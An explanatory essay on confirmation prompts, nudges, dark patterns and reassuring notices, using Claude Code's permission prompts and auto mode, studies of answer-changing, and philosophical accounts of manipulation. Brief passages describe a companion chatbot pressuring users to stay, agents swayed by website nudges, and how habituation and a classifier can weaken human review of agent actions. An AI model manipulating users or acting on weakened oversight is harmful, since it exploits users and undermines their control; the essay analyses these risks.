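# Nudges and confirmation prompts in AI-mediated decisions: when they help users reflect and when they steer them

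## What confirmation prompts, nudges and reassuring notices are

A confirmation prompt is a question that software shows after a person makes a choice and before it takes effect, so that the person can confirm or reconsider. Computers have shown these prompts for decades, often to stop people from deleting the wrong file. The prompts now also appear when people work with artificial intelligence, where the choice is often one the AI has made.

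One example of a confirmation prompt comes from Claude Code, an Anthropic tool in which an AI model writes and changes software. Suppose a programmer has asked it to fix a bug, and the model is about to run the project's tests. In Manual mode, the work stops and a box appears with the title "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands), the description "Run the test suite" and the command itself, `npm test`. Below these are the question "Do you want to proceed?" and four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for this kind of command; yes, and switch to auto mode; no.

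An AI agent, such as Claude Code, is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions like running commands, sending files or buying things. A permission prompt is a confirmation prompt in which an agent asks a person to approve its next action.

The layout of the box may matter as much as the question. Three of the four answers begin with "yes". The "don't ask again" answer saves a rule that applies to later sessions in the same project, so one keystroke can settle many future cases. Auto mode hands the review to a second AI model, and a tip above the command draws attention to it. A "no" without a typed reason stops the agent's turn. The programmer can pick any of the four answers, but Anthropic chose their number, order and wording.

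### Choice architecture and nudges

Choice architecture is the way a designer presents options to the person who chooses. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Its introduction, *The Cafeteria*, describes an invented director of school food services, Carolyn, who learns that a dish's place in the line affects how much of it pupils eat. She could order the dishes for the pupils' benefit, at random, for profit, or to match what the pupils would pick "on their own". Thaler and Sunstein think the last option, though it sounds the most respectful, is hard to carry out because what the pupils pick depends on the order. Since the dishes have to stand in some order, they conclude that no design is neutral. *Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2014) calls whoever creates the environment in which people choose a choice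 architect, and adds that the environment's features can influence people who never notice them. Even a program that never asks for confirmation has a choice architecture, which lets every slip go through.

A nudge is a change in choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without removing options or much changing their costs. In *The Cafeteria*, placing fruit at eye level counts as a nudge, but banning junk food does not. Thaler and Sunstein require a nudge to be "easy and cheap to avoid", and they concede in a footnote that mental effort is also a cost. Hiding the candy therefore remains a nudge only while pupils can find it with little effort. By their second test, a nudge is anything that significantly changes what real people do but that an Econ, their term for a perfectly rational chooser, would ignore.

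Confirmation prompts pass the first test more easily than the second. A bare "Are you sure?" contains no new information, so an Econ would answer yes and carry on. "This will also delete the 40 photos in the folder" might change even an Econ's mind, because it adds information. Many prompts both interrupt and inform, and when someone then changes course, it is hard to know whether the interruption or the information caused the change.

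Thaler and Sunstein called their position libertarian paternalism before they adopted the word "nudge". They held that institutions may steer people towards choices that leave them better off by their own judgment, as long as anyone can easily opt out. According to UChicago News, Thaler first pitched the book as "Libertarian Paternalism is Not an Oxymoron", which left publishers unconvinced, and a publisher that had turned it down later suggested "Nudge". A footnote in the book distinguishes a nudge, a mild push or a poke in the ribs, from the Yiddish "noodge", a pest who won't stop complaining. A dialog box that users have to dismiss repeatedly can resemble a noodge.

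The definition of a nudge does not require good intentions. *Digital Nudging* (Schneider, Weinmann and vom Brocke, 2018) applies the idea to the design of websites and apps. One of its everyday examples is a supermarket that puts its highest-markup goods at eye level, a nudge that benefits the shop. Philosophers disagree about when this kind of influence becomes manipulation.

### Neighbouring terms

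Friction is added time or effort before an action, whether it helps or hinders the person. *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (2020), a survey of nudging techniques, includes friction and gives the example of a device that drops the bike keys when someone takes the car key. Every confirmation prompt adds some friction, even if it takes only a second.

Sludge is friction that keeps people from doing what they want. The standard example is a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel.

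A dark pattern is an interface design that pushes users towards choices that benefit the designer at the users' expense. One example is confirmshaming, where the button for declining an offer reads something like "No thanks, I prefer to pay full price". Sobolev and Lesic (2022) analyse confirmshaming in *Online Choice Architecture* as a mixture of framing, defaults and visual manipulation, and note that dark patterns often combine several such practices. This makes them hard to study, since an experiment on one practice may miss the combined effect.

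A confirmation nudge is a confirmation prompt that names one alternative and invites the person to switch to it. The term comes from the marketing researcher Marissa Sharif and three co-authors. *How a Confirmation Nudge Can Make Customers Buy More*, published by Knowledge at Wharton, describes their work. For example, a customer who picks the basic plan sees the question "Do you want to upgrade to the premium plan?" before paying. The same question can also be worded to emphasize staying with the basic plan: "Do you want to proceed without upgrading?"

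A reassuring notice is a message that signals that a choice, an answer or a system is safe, checked or under the user's control, and it needs no reply. For example, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) states that under auto mode, "safe actions go ahead, and risky ones are blocked". In the company's technical documentation, *Permission modes* states only that auto mode "reduces permission prompts but does not guarantee safety". A user who has read only the first statement has less reason to check what the agent did.

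### A short history of "Are you sure?"

The confirmation dialog is much older than the theory of nudging. In MS-DOS, the text-based system that preceded Windows, a user who typed the command to delete everything in a directory saw "All files in directory will be deleted! Are you sure (Y/N)?" Windows programs adopted the question, and it became unpopular. Microsoft's *Confirmations*, a design guide from the time of Windows 7, shows a box containing only "Are you sure?" and labels it "the original annoying confirmation". Users have just asked for the action, so they obviously want it. They soon learn to dismiss such boxes without reading them, and the boxes then no longer prevent mistakes. Psychologists call this decline in attention to a repeated prompt habituation. The University of Alberta's *Human Error*, a set of lecture slides, jokingly illustrates it with a user who twice confirms the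 deletion of a file named "masterpiece" before realizing the mistake.

Microsoft's guide recommended adding a small "speed bump" to the wording of confirmation prompts. A button that reads "Uninstall anyway" instead of "Uninstall" hints that there is a reason to stop. The guide also recommended preselecting the safe answer for risky actions. By its rule, a question is worth asking if users are likely to give each possible answer some of the time. If 98 percent of them will give the same answer, the prompt should be removed, with possible exceptions for security, legal and safety matters. *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, an article in the web design magazine *A List Apart*, argues that programs should let users reverse mistakes instead of warning them, because people form habits and no warning can prevent every mistake. Google's email service does this when it deletes a message at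 once and offers to restore it.

The Windows guide also uses the term "ulterior motive confirmations" for prompts that are phrased as questions but meant to advertise a feature, a forerunner of the commercial confirmation nudge. Microsoft advised against them but objected only mildly, saying there is usually a more direct way to make the point.

This older advice doesn't fit permission prompts well. Undo doesn't help once an agent has sent a confidential file to a stranger. By Anthropic's count, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, so the 98 percent rule would come close to eliminating them if it had no exception for security.

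### What an AI changes

Microsoft defined a confirmation as the direct result of an action the user had initiated. A programmer decided in advance which actions would trigger the confirmation box and what text it would show. An AI can initiate the action, decide whether it needs confirmation, and write the text.

An AI system can determine when to show a confirmation prompt. Sunstein proposed an early example in *The Civility Check*, written when *Nudge* had just come out. The software would recognise an angry email and ask the writer whether to send it. It would have to judge tone, since a vicious message may contain no swear words. In a stronger version, it would send the message only if the writer asked again twenty-four hours later. Sunstein calls the Civility Check a helpful nudge, but a day's delay is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a nudge be "easy and cheap to avoid",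 unless the writer chose the setting or can switch it off.

Claude Code now works similarly. In Manual mode, fixed rules determine when the programmer sees a prompt. Commands that only read files mostly run without one, while commands longer than 10,000 characters always trigger one. In auto mode, which became the usual starting mode during 2026, a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classes as dangerous. After a block, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. According to Anthropic, the tool returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The programmer sees far fewer prompts in auto mode, and which ones appear depends largely on how the second model classifies actions. It can block safe actions or allow dangerous ones.

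An AI can also word the question for each user, whereas older dialog boxes showed everyone the same text. *AI as Extraherics* (2024), a paper on AI systems meant to make people think harder, cites a project by Wu and colleagues on problematic smartphone use, in which a language model (an AI system that generates text) wrote personalised messages using different persuasion strategies. A prompt written this way could mention the one consequence the user cares about, but it could equally use the wording that the user is least able to resist. Such prompts are also harder to audit because each user may see different text.

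The largest change is that the AI may have chosen the action that the user is asked to approve. The programmer wanted a working program, and the model chose to run `npm test`. To answer the prompt properly, the programmer must work out what the command does and whether it serves the purpose, whereas someone deleting a file already knows why. When an agent acts without asking, the person has no part in the decision but still bears the consequences. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) makes this point about agents that operate websites for their users. These agents encounter the same preselected boxes as human visitors, and the user bears the consequences if the boxes sway the agent.

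### Four situations

Prompts and notices that look alike on the screen can differ in who made the choice and who raises the question.

| Situation | Who chose first | Who asks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system questions the user's own choice | The user | The system, by a fixed rule | "Do you want the yearly plan instead?" |
| An AI flags a likely error in the user's work | The user | The AI, after judging the work | A warning that a drafted email sounds angry |
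| An agent asks permission for its action | The agent | The agent, or the software around it | The box for `npm test` |
| A notice reassures the user about an AI's output | The AI | Nobody | "Checked against trusted sources" under a chatbot's answer |

In practice, these messages differ in how much the recipient already knows. A customer who picked the monthly plan has reasons for it, good or bad, and the question can only prompt the customer to reconsider them. The author of the email has to weigh a claim that may be false. The programmer may lack the skill to assess the command, so a result from a subscription page is weak evidence about how people approve commands. Unlike the other three, a reassuring notice gives the reader a reason to stop checking.

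Advice from an AI falls between these cases. For example, software may prompt a doctor to recheck a diagnosis that an AI suggested and the doctor accepted. The doctor chose to accept it, but relied on the AI's reasoning. The danger is overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong.

### Three questions for the evidence

To study whether a prompt makes people think, researchers use process measures, which record what people did or wrote, such as how long they paused, whether they opened the details, and what reasons they gave. A pause is ambiguous because someone who takes ten seconds to respond to a prompt to run `npm test` may be thinking about the command or reading a message on another screen.

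Counting how many people switch after a nudge does not show whether it moved them towards what they want. If more customers take the yearly plan after a confirmation nudge, the nudge has worked for the seller, but the customers may or may not be better off. The standard in *The Cafeteria* is that choosers should end up better off "as judged by themselves", so a researcher has to find out what they want by some means other than the choice under study. One way is to ask people for their preferences beforehand, or assign them some, and then measure choice inconsistency, which is how often they pick an option that is worse by those preferences.

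Testing whether a prompt changes what happens to people requires outcome measures, such as money lost, files recovered or a patient's health. A prompt can do everything else well and still not change the outcome. For example, the writer of an angry email may stop, reflect and soften two sentences before sending it, but the recipient may be just as hurt.

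## Psychological theory: how a second question changes a choice

A customer picks the monthly plan, and a box appears: "Do you want the yearly plan instead?" If she switches, she may have noticed an option she had skipped, or used the extra seconds to work out the price per month. She may also have guessed that the company knew something about her, felt foolish saying no, or pressed whichever button was bigger. A seller who only counts switches can't tell which explanation is right. But they lead to different predictions about which customers will switch, and about what happens when the seller rewords the question or asks it every week.

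### Attention to the other option

According to Knowledge at Wharton, Marissa Sharif and her co-authors think their confirmation nudge works because customers focus on the plan they have already picked and ignore the alternative until the question mentions it. If so, a question that names the alternative should move more people than one about keeping the original plan, and in their research it did. The question should also have little effect when people look at the alternative and see that it is worse. In their research, the effect largely disappeared when the nudged option was clearly inferior.

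Attention protects people only from alternatives whose faults they can see. A yearly plan can look cheaper and still be a bad deal for someone who will stop using the product after a few months.

AI assistance may redirect attention in a similar way. In *Decoding AI's Nudge*, Li, Lu and Yin (2024) model a person's judgment as a weighted sum of the facts of a case and treat AI assistance as a change in the weights. They fitted the model to people's predictions about diabetes. When the AI highlighted the facts that most influenced its prediction but gave no recommendation, the highlights seemed to redirect intuitive decision makers more than reflective ones.

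### Time to think

*How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research* (Isler and Yilmaz, 2022) found that forcing people to wait 10 or 20 seconds before answering made no measurable difference to how many puzzles they solved, even though the screen told them to consider carefully. The online experiment, with 3,667 British adults, tested the idea that people err because they answer too fast. If so, any pause should help, whatever the prompt says, and a longer pause should help more. Participants were given five puzzles that have tempting wrong answers. The control groups solved 2.24 on average, while people with a five-second limit solved about 1.5.

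One version of the experiment closely resembled a confirmation prompt. Participants answered under the five-second limit, then saw their answer again with an instruction to revise or confirm it after at least ten seconds. Their scores rose from about 1.6 to about 2.1, roughly what the control groups scored without any prompt. Most of the gain therefore only made up for the effect of the time limit, and comparing just the first and second answers would overstate how much the prompt helped. A pause probably helps people who were hurrying but does little for others.

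Other techniques did raise scores above the control level. Asking for a written reason and paying 20 pence per correct answer each helped slightly, and training that explained common errors helped more.

### "Why would it ask?"

In conversation, someone who asks "are you sure?" usually has a reason. Users may assume the same of software and take the question as a hint that they chose badly. If so, the prompt should have the most effect when it is rare and comes from a source that seems knowledgeable, and less effect when the source stands to profit. It should also make people who chose correctly doubt their choice, since they get the same hint.

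The earlier point that a bare "Are you sure?" gives a perfectly rational chooser no information applies only to prompts that follow every choice. If the software asks only when it has detected a problem, the question is evidence of a problem, and even a perfectly rational chooser should take it seriously.

The direction of the hint's effect depends on how much people trust the AI. In the model by Li and colleagues, when the AI contradicts people, those who trust it may move towards its recommendation, while sceptics may hold on to their own judgment more firmly. An AI that questions people's choices could therefore influence many of them but show almost no average effect, because the opposing effects cancel out.

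### Effort and abandonment

Answering a question takes effort, and some people will choose whichever response is quickest. Depending on the layout, that could be "yes", "no" or closing the window. On this account, a prompt should shift choices toward the easiest option, and more people should quit as the prompt demands more effort.

Isler and Yilmaz recorded how many people quit their study. In the control group, which had no extra task, one person quit and 202 finished. In the two groups that had to write eight sentences about a past decision, nearly a third quit. Only 12 of 221 people quit when they had to write a reason for each answer, but the median time on the five puzzles rose from 93 seconds to 389, a large increase for a small gain in accuracy. Shops face the same problem when a confirmation nudge leads some customers to abandon the purchase. A fair test has to count everyone who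 saw the prompt, because the people who stay may be more patient or more interested than those who left.

### Shame and regret

Confirmshaming words the refusal button so that clicking it is embarrassing, which works on how people see themselves. It should cause switches even when the alternative has no merits, so its effect should shrink less than an attention effect as the alternative gets worse. The effect should also depend heavily on the wording of the refusal.

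Fear of regret often leads people to keep their first choice. Kruger, Wirtz and Miller (2005) argue in *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy* that changing a right answer to a wrong one causes more "if only" self-reproach than failing to change a wrong one. People who anticipate this will keep their answers more often than they should. A confirmation prompt might instead make people afraid to keep their choice, because if it turned out badly they would remember ignoring a warning. Which fear is stronger probably depends on whether the prompt sounds like a warning or a formality.

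Some people recognize that an intuitive judgment is irrational and follow it anyway, which *The Empirical Case for Acquiescing to Intuition* calls acquiescence. A prompt can therefore make people doubt their choice without leading them to change it.

### Responsibility

Clicking "yes" creates a record that the person agreed. If an AI agent's command then deletes the wrong folder, the company can cite that approval.

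Feeling answerable could make people more careful, which might be part of why written reasons helped in the puzzle experiment. But a confirmation prompt could also make both sides less careful. The designer might rely on the user to catch dangerous commands, while the user assumes the designer would never offer one. To test this, an experimenter could plant a few bad actions among the requests and tell only some users that they are accountable for what they approve. If accountability makes people careful, those users should catch more of the bad actions than the others do. If the prompt only shifts the blame, they should approve just as many, or refuse more good and bad actions alike. Users who can't read the commands seem most likely to refuse more of both.

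### Habituation

Habituation is a form of learning. *Investigation the role of contrast on habituation and sensitisation effects* excludes sensory and muscle fatigue from its definition, so even an alert user can stop noticing a confirmation prompt. The article also describes an opposing process, sensitization, in which responses grow over the first few encounters before they decay.

The decline can be fast. The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, describe a corresponding effect in the brain, whose response to an image weakens when the person sees it again. Some of this is harmless, since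 people don't need 15 seconds to reread a familiar sentence. It becomes dangerous when the text changes and the user responds as if it were still the old question.

According to *When information security depends on font size*, habituation may also spread to a warning people have never seen if it resembles notifications they know. Frequent prompts about harmless actions can therefore make people pay less attention to a rare prompt about a dangerous one. An experiment that shows a prompt once will overstate its effect the hundredth time someone sees it. Claude Code users approve the great majority of its permission prompts. Habituation could explain this, but so could the tool mostly proposing harmless commands.

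### How a reassuring notice works

A reassuring notice lowers the risk that people perceive. When the notice is accurate, this saves them unnecessary checks. However, *When information security depends on font size* notes that people with little awareness of a risk may disregard warnings about it, so a reassuring notice could also make the next warning less effective.

Other notices offer control, such as "You can stop the agent at any time." Users have this control only if they can tell when to stop the agent and can do so before it causes damage. Otherwise the notice gives them a false sense of control, and they may delegate riskier tasks as a result. If so, people with an ineffective stop button should delegate more than people without one.

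Both effects can reduce checking. Suppose an AI's answers are wrong 10 percent of the time and users check half of them, catching every error in the answers they check. They are left with wrong answers 5 percent of the time. If a notice that reads "Checked against trusted sources" cuts their checking to one answer in five, that figure rises to 8 percent. The extra source check would have to lower the AI's own error rate to 6.25 percent for users to break even. With a smaller improvement, users would be left with more errors than before even though the AI had become more accurate.

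An AI's answer may reassure people even when no notice accompanies it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), just having the option to consult an AI nearly eliminated participants' willingness to withhold an answer, although they were still free to do so. AI advice also nearly doubled their reported confidence, and paying them for accuracy did not bring back the "I don't know" answers. These experiments tested advice, so we can only guess at the separate effect of a notice.

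### Whether people correct themselves

The advice students often hear, to stick with their first answer, is mostly wrong. Among the pathology training directors surveyed in *Pathology program directors beliefs on changing answers and literature review*, 83 percent had heard it during their careers. Ouyang, Harik and colleagues (2019), in *Investigation of answer changes on the USMLE® Step 2 Clinical Knowledge examination*, analysed the records of 27,830 people taking a US medical licensing exam. In a one-hour block of 40 to 45 questions, the average examinee went back to 16 and left 14.6 of them unchanged. Of the 1.4 answers the examinee changed, 0.59 went from wrong to right, 0.40 went from right to wrong, and nearly all the others went from one wrong answer to another.

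The net gain is about a fifth of a question per block, so second thoughts helped only a little. Stronger examinees had a better ratio of good changes to bad changes than weaker ones. Changes from wrong to right took 44 seconds on average, slightly less than changes from right to wrong, which is a reason for caution when using pauses as a process measure.

Changing the same answer more than once seems to help less. In *Answer changing in multiple choice assessment change that answer when in doubt*, a smaller study of 79 students, 48 percent of first changes corrected an error and 22 percent introduced one. When students changed the same answer again, 78 percent of the changes replaced one wrong answer with another, though only 19 students changed an answer more than once.

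Students taking an exam choose which answers to reconsider without being prompted, and people have some idea of where they are weak. In PsyPost's *Should you rely on first instincts when answering a multiple choice exam*, a researcher describes asking students to mark each exam answer as "guess" or "known". Students who kept their first answer on the questions they were least sure of were wrong more than half the time. If a prompt follows every choice, people also have to revisit the answers they were right to feel sure of.

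Results are less encouraging when people are told to reconsider. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, gave 186 students four invented cases. A control group wrote down their first impressions, while others had to list evidence for and against theirs and propose two or six alternatives. The control group's first impressions were right 47 percent of the time. Final diagnoses after reflection were right 42 and 41 percent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The students who reflected corrected 30 wrong diagnoses but replaced 40 correct ones with wrong ones. The correct diagnosis was on their list about 70 percent of the time, so they often thought of it but failed to choose it.

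Mamede, Hautz and colleagues got a better result in *Think Twice*, a study of 167 physicians and eight difficult cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, average accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.26 when the physicians revisited each case. Among those given no instructions for the second look, the closest condition to a plain "are you sure?", it rose from 0.21 to 0.23. Groups that had to look for evidence improved somewhat more, but differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

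Psychologists have studied how prompts change people's answers most closely with the bat-and-ball puzzle. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs ten cents, but the correct answer is five. Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick ran 59 studies on this puzzle with more than 70,000 participants. The cognitive scientist Nick Byrd reviews the studies in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, and an economist's blog post, *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023), gives many of the numbers. In one comparison, warning people that many miss the problem raised the share of correct answers from 13 to 23 percent. Telling people that ten cents was wrong raised the share by 16 to 23 percentage points, but many still failed. When Meyer and Frederick asked people to consider the correct answer, five cents, 31 percent got it right.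 When they simply told people to enter it, 77 percent did.

Meyer and Frederick call people who correct themselves after the hint "careless", and those who can't or won't "hopeless". A confirmation prompt can help the careless. *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of how many there are. The researchers told 4,407 people exactly which puzzles they had got wrong and let them try again. The average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8, so people fixed fewer than one in four of their errors.

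The others often lacked a method. In *Adieu Bias*, a French experiment, participants gave a quick answer and then a considered one. Without training, 33 percent of quick answers and 43 percent of considered ones were right. In another group, the share of quick answers that were right rose from 38 to 83 percent after participants saw short explanations of three problems of each type. Second thoughts do better on some other tasks. In *Deliberation in Guesstimation*, where people estimated quantities, the considered estimate was more accurate than the gut estimate 62.9 percent of the time.

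People also defend answers because they produced them. Meyer describes an example in CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts*. He and Frederick told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10, while another group arrived at those prices by solving the puzzle wrongly. They asked both groups whether the prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone in the first group made a mistake, but three-quarters of the second group tried to argue that the prices did differ by $100. Permission prompts may reduce this problem because people are reviewing the agent's choice and have less reason to defend it, though they also tend to know less about it.

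### The arithmetic of switching

Whether a prompt raises accuracy depends on how many people were right to begin with. Take a choice between two options, one of which is right for the person. Let *a* be the share of people who choose correctly at first, *w* the probability that a wrong chooser switches after the prompt, and *r* the probability that a right chooser switches. The share who end up right is then

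*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*w*

Suppose a share *a* of users choose correctly at first. After the prompt, a fraction *r* of them switch to a wrong choice, and a fraction *w* of the other users switch to the right one. The share who end up right is *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*w*. Accuracy improves only if more users switch from wrong to right than from right to wrong, so (1 − *a*)*w* must exceed *ar*, or equivalently, *w*/*r* must exceed *a*/(1 − *a*).

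Suppose 80 of 100 people choose correctly, so that *a* = 0.8 and *w*/*r* must exceed 4 for the prompt to raise accuracy. If *w* = 0.3, 6 of the 20 people who chose wrongly switch to the correct option. If *r* = 0.05, 4 of the 80 who chose correctly switch to a wrong one, and accuracy rises to 82 percent. If *r* = 0.10, 8 of them switch, and accuracy falls to 78 percent, even though people who chose wrongly were three times as likely to switch as those who chose correctly.

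For a second question to improve accuracy, the switching rate of wrong choosers divided by that of right choosers must exceed a threshold, which rises steeply with initial accuracy. If half of the people are right at first, wrong choosers need only be more likely to switch than right ones. If 95 percent are right, wrong choosers must be more than 19 times as likely to switch. This may help explain why reconsidering helped the physicians in the study by Mamede and colleagues. Their initial accuracy was around 0.22, which puts the threshold at only about 0.28, so they could have abandoned right answers three times as readily as wrong ones and still gained. The students tested by Lambe and colleagues were right nearly half the time at first, which puts the threshold at about 0.9. The study's published figures imply that the students corrected roughly 14 percent of wrong diagnoses and spoiled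 roughly 21 percent of right ones, a ratio of about 0.7, which is below the threshold.

Untrained participants in *Adieu Bias* corrected about 24 percent of their wrong quick answers and abandoned about 19 percent of their right ones, as estimated again from the averages. These changes raised their accuracy from 33 to 43 percent. If people who started at 80 percent changed their answers at the same rates, their accuracy would fall to 70 percent. The real drop could be smaller, because people may hold on to right answers more firmly when a task is easy, but a prompt that helps with hard puzzles may well reduce accuracy on routine choices.

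With more than two options, the test is even harder to pass, because someone who chose wrongly can switch to another wrong option, and only switches to the right option count towards *w*.

### Asking only when something looks wrong

Software can improve these odds by choosing when to ask. Suppose it shows the prompt on 70 percent of wrong choices and 10 percent of right ones, with *a* = 0.8, *w* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.10, the values at which the prompt did harm before. Of the 20 users in 100 who choose wrongly, 14 see the prompt and 4.2 switch on average. Of the 80 who choose rightly, 8 see it and 0.8 switch. Accuracy rises from 80 to 83.4 percent.

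Only 22 people in 100 see a prompt, which should slow habituation. Of those 22, 14 have chosen wrongly, so users who notice this have good reason to take the question seriously. Some of the 8 who chose correctly will then take it seriously too, but more than half of them would have to switch before the prompt did harm on balance.

All this depends on a detector that can recognise a wrong choice. A missing attachment is easy to detect, but detecting a wrong choice of subscription would require information about what the customer wants. The seller may also have built the software to detect customers who could pay more.

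### Prompts that push one way

Many commercial prompts go only to people who chose a particular option. If a shop asks monthly customers whether they want the yearly plan but never asks yearly customers about the monthly one, the prompt can only move people from monthly to yearly. Yearly subscriptions would rise even if every monthly customer answered by tossing a coin.

Suppose 65 of 100 customers pick the monthly plan, which is right for 52 of them and wrong for 13. The shop asks all 65 a second question and, as before, 30 percent of the wrong choosers and 10 percent of the right choosers switch. On average, 3.9 customers move to a plan that suits them better and 5.2 to one that suits them worse. Yearly subscriptions rise from 35 to about 44, which would look like a success in the shop's sales figures, but the number of customers on the right plan falls by 1.3.

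A fairer test would also ask the yearly customers the same question. If customers switch because the question draws their attention to an option they had neglected, some yearly customers should find that the monthly plan suits them better.

A one-way prompt can still serve the user. If a bank asks for confirmation only before transfers to unknown accounts, the prompt can prevent transfers but never cause them. Most customers would want this if the mistakes they fear are payments to fraudsters. Permission prompts are also one-way. A prompt before `npm test` lets the programmer stop the command, but it can't alert them when the agent skips a test it should have run.

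## Ethical theory: where support ends and manipulation begins

A shop that asks only its monthly customers to reconsider can leave them worse off on balance. Whether it has also manipulated them is a separate question, since people can give bad advice quite openly. Philosophers define manipulation in several ways, and the same box on a screen can pass under one definition and fail under another. Four prompts help to compare them:

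- A social app judges a drafted comment to be rude and asks "Post anyway?", with the buttons "Edit" and "Post".
- A customer who has picked a monthly plan sees "Switch to yearly and save 20 percent?", with the buttons "Switch" and "Keep monthly".
- A user says goodbye to a companion chatbot, a program built to act as a friend or partner, and it answers "Leaving already?"
- An AI agent asks to run a command, with the buttons "Allow" and "Deny".

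### Better off and free to refuse

Thaler and Sunstein accept a nudge if it makes people better off by their own judgment and is easy to refuse. They answer critics who object to nudging altogether by arguing that choice architecture is unavoidable, just as a school cafeteria has to arrange its food in some order. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) agree that choice architecture is unavoidable, though they describe an alternative to nudging.

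In a counterexample from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a man named Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't help bumping into people. He uses the crowding to knock a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. Likewise, every screen influences people somehow, but that doesn't excuse whatever influence a designer chooses on purpose.

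The example shows that the inevitability argument fails on its own. It doesn't refute Thaler and Sunstein's two conditions, since the shove meets neither of them. But the justification for a nudge must then rest entirely on those conditions. This is especially true of confirmation prompts, because nobody has to ask a customer the same thing twice, whereas dishes have to be arranged in some order.

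Both conditions are harder to apply than they sound. People may judge their own interests differently before and after a prompt. Grüne-Yanoff, in *Boosts vs. Nudges from a Welfarist Perspective*, points out that a nudge works whether or not the person understands it, agrees with it or takes part, so whoever proposes the nudge has to justify it. A seller who says that customers can always click "no" has addressed only their freedom to refuse. But Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff note that defaults exploit inertia and avoid conscious thought, so people may not reverse them as easily as the theory assumes.

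Sunstein later defined manipulation, and *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) quotes a version in which an influence is manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This makes manipulation a matter of degree, which suits prompts because most of them engage reflection a little.

The problem with Sunstein's definition of manipulation is the word "sufficiently". Sunstein allows that hidden manipulation might be right in extreme cases, such as saving a kidnapping victim. Susser and colleagues object that if tricking the kidnapper is right, the trick must have engaged his reflection as much as it should have, so by Sunstein's definition it wasn't manipulation. Sunstein could answer that "sufficiently" means enough for the person to decide well, whatever excuse the influencer has. But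 someone would still have to judge how much reflection each decision deserves, including small ones like a five-dollar purchase. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein doubts in his 2025 book that a precise definition is possible and settles for an approximate one that would serve in law.

### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as deliberately hidden influence, which distinguishes it from persuasion and coercion. Persuasion openly offers reasons or incentives. Coercion removes every acceptable option but one, though the victim knows what is happening and can explain it later. A manipulator influences a decision without the person's knowledge, so the person cannot take that influence into account. Susser and colleagues observe that people feel used after giving in to coercion, but feel played when they discover they were manipulated. Manipulators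 usually exploit weaknesses in how people decide, and they become more dangerous when they target one individual's weaknesses, but influence can be manipulative without either.

Susser and colleagues support this with two stories about someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In one, friends openly tempt the person with the finest martinis, and the person gives in. In the other, friends quietly post articles about alcohol and weight gain where the person will see them, and the person stays sober. Susser and colleagues think only the second group of friends manipulated the person, even though the person made the better choice in that story.

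Sunstein had argued against making hiddenness the criterion for manipulation because it is unclear what has to be in the open, such as whether a government that puts gruesome pictures on cigarette packs must also explain the psychology of disgust. Susser and colleagues reply that a smoker can guess roughly why the pictures are there, and that this is enough. But if the alcohol industry had paid officials to add the pictures so that smokers would take up drinking, the public would rightly feel manipulated. On this view, people need to know the approximate purpose, and a designer hides it by letting them rely on a reasonable but false assumption.

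Susser and colleagues discuss a confirmation prompt used by Uber. When drivers tried to log out, the app could ask "Are you sure you want to go offline?", tell them that demand was high and urge them to keep earning. Susser and colleagues judge that this was not manipulative, because Uber did not hide the pressure and did little to target particular drivers. They would worry if Uber timed the messages to drivers' unpaid bills. They are more critical of Uber's demand maps, which mixed current demand with predictions and so misled drivers about where they could earn more.

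Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are difficult for this account because most people call them manipulative, even though their targets usually notice them. Susser and colleagues answer that if you can't resist an open guilt trip, it has coerced you, and if you can resist but don't, you have simply acted on bad reasons. They say the same of a worker who, to win a promotion, openly tempts a recovering alcoholic to relapse. Many readers will find that hard to accept. The account also implies that confirmshaming hardly counts as manipulation, because it is visible.

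### Bad reasons, carelessness and pressure

The account of manipulation in *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) can explain what is wrong with confirmshaming. Noggle argues that people manipulate someone when they try to make that person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should fit the situation. A customer has no reason to be ashamed of declining a newsletter, so a button designed to shame her for it is manipulative, even if the shaming is open.

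Under this theory, the ideals that count are the influencer's, which is why Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes it as "influencer-centered". Honest mistakes therefore don't count as manipulation, so a product manager who sincerely believes that the yearly plan suits everyone doesn't manipulate the customers she misleads. The philosopher Anne Barnhill avoids that result by asking instead whether the influence makes people fall short of ideals in ways likely to be against their own interest.

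Nagging creates a difficulty here too, because a nagged parent need not believe or feel anything false. In 2025 Noggle proposed a broader Mistake Account, under which pressure is manipulative when it gets people to act against their own better judgment. An example would be a user who has decided to go to sleep but keeps chatting because leaving feels rude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether manipulative pressure always works this way.

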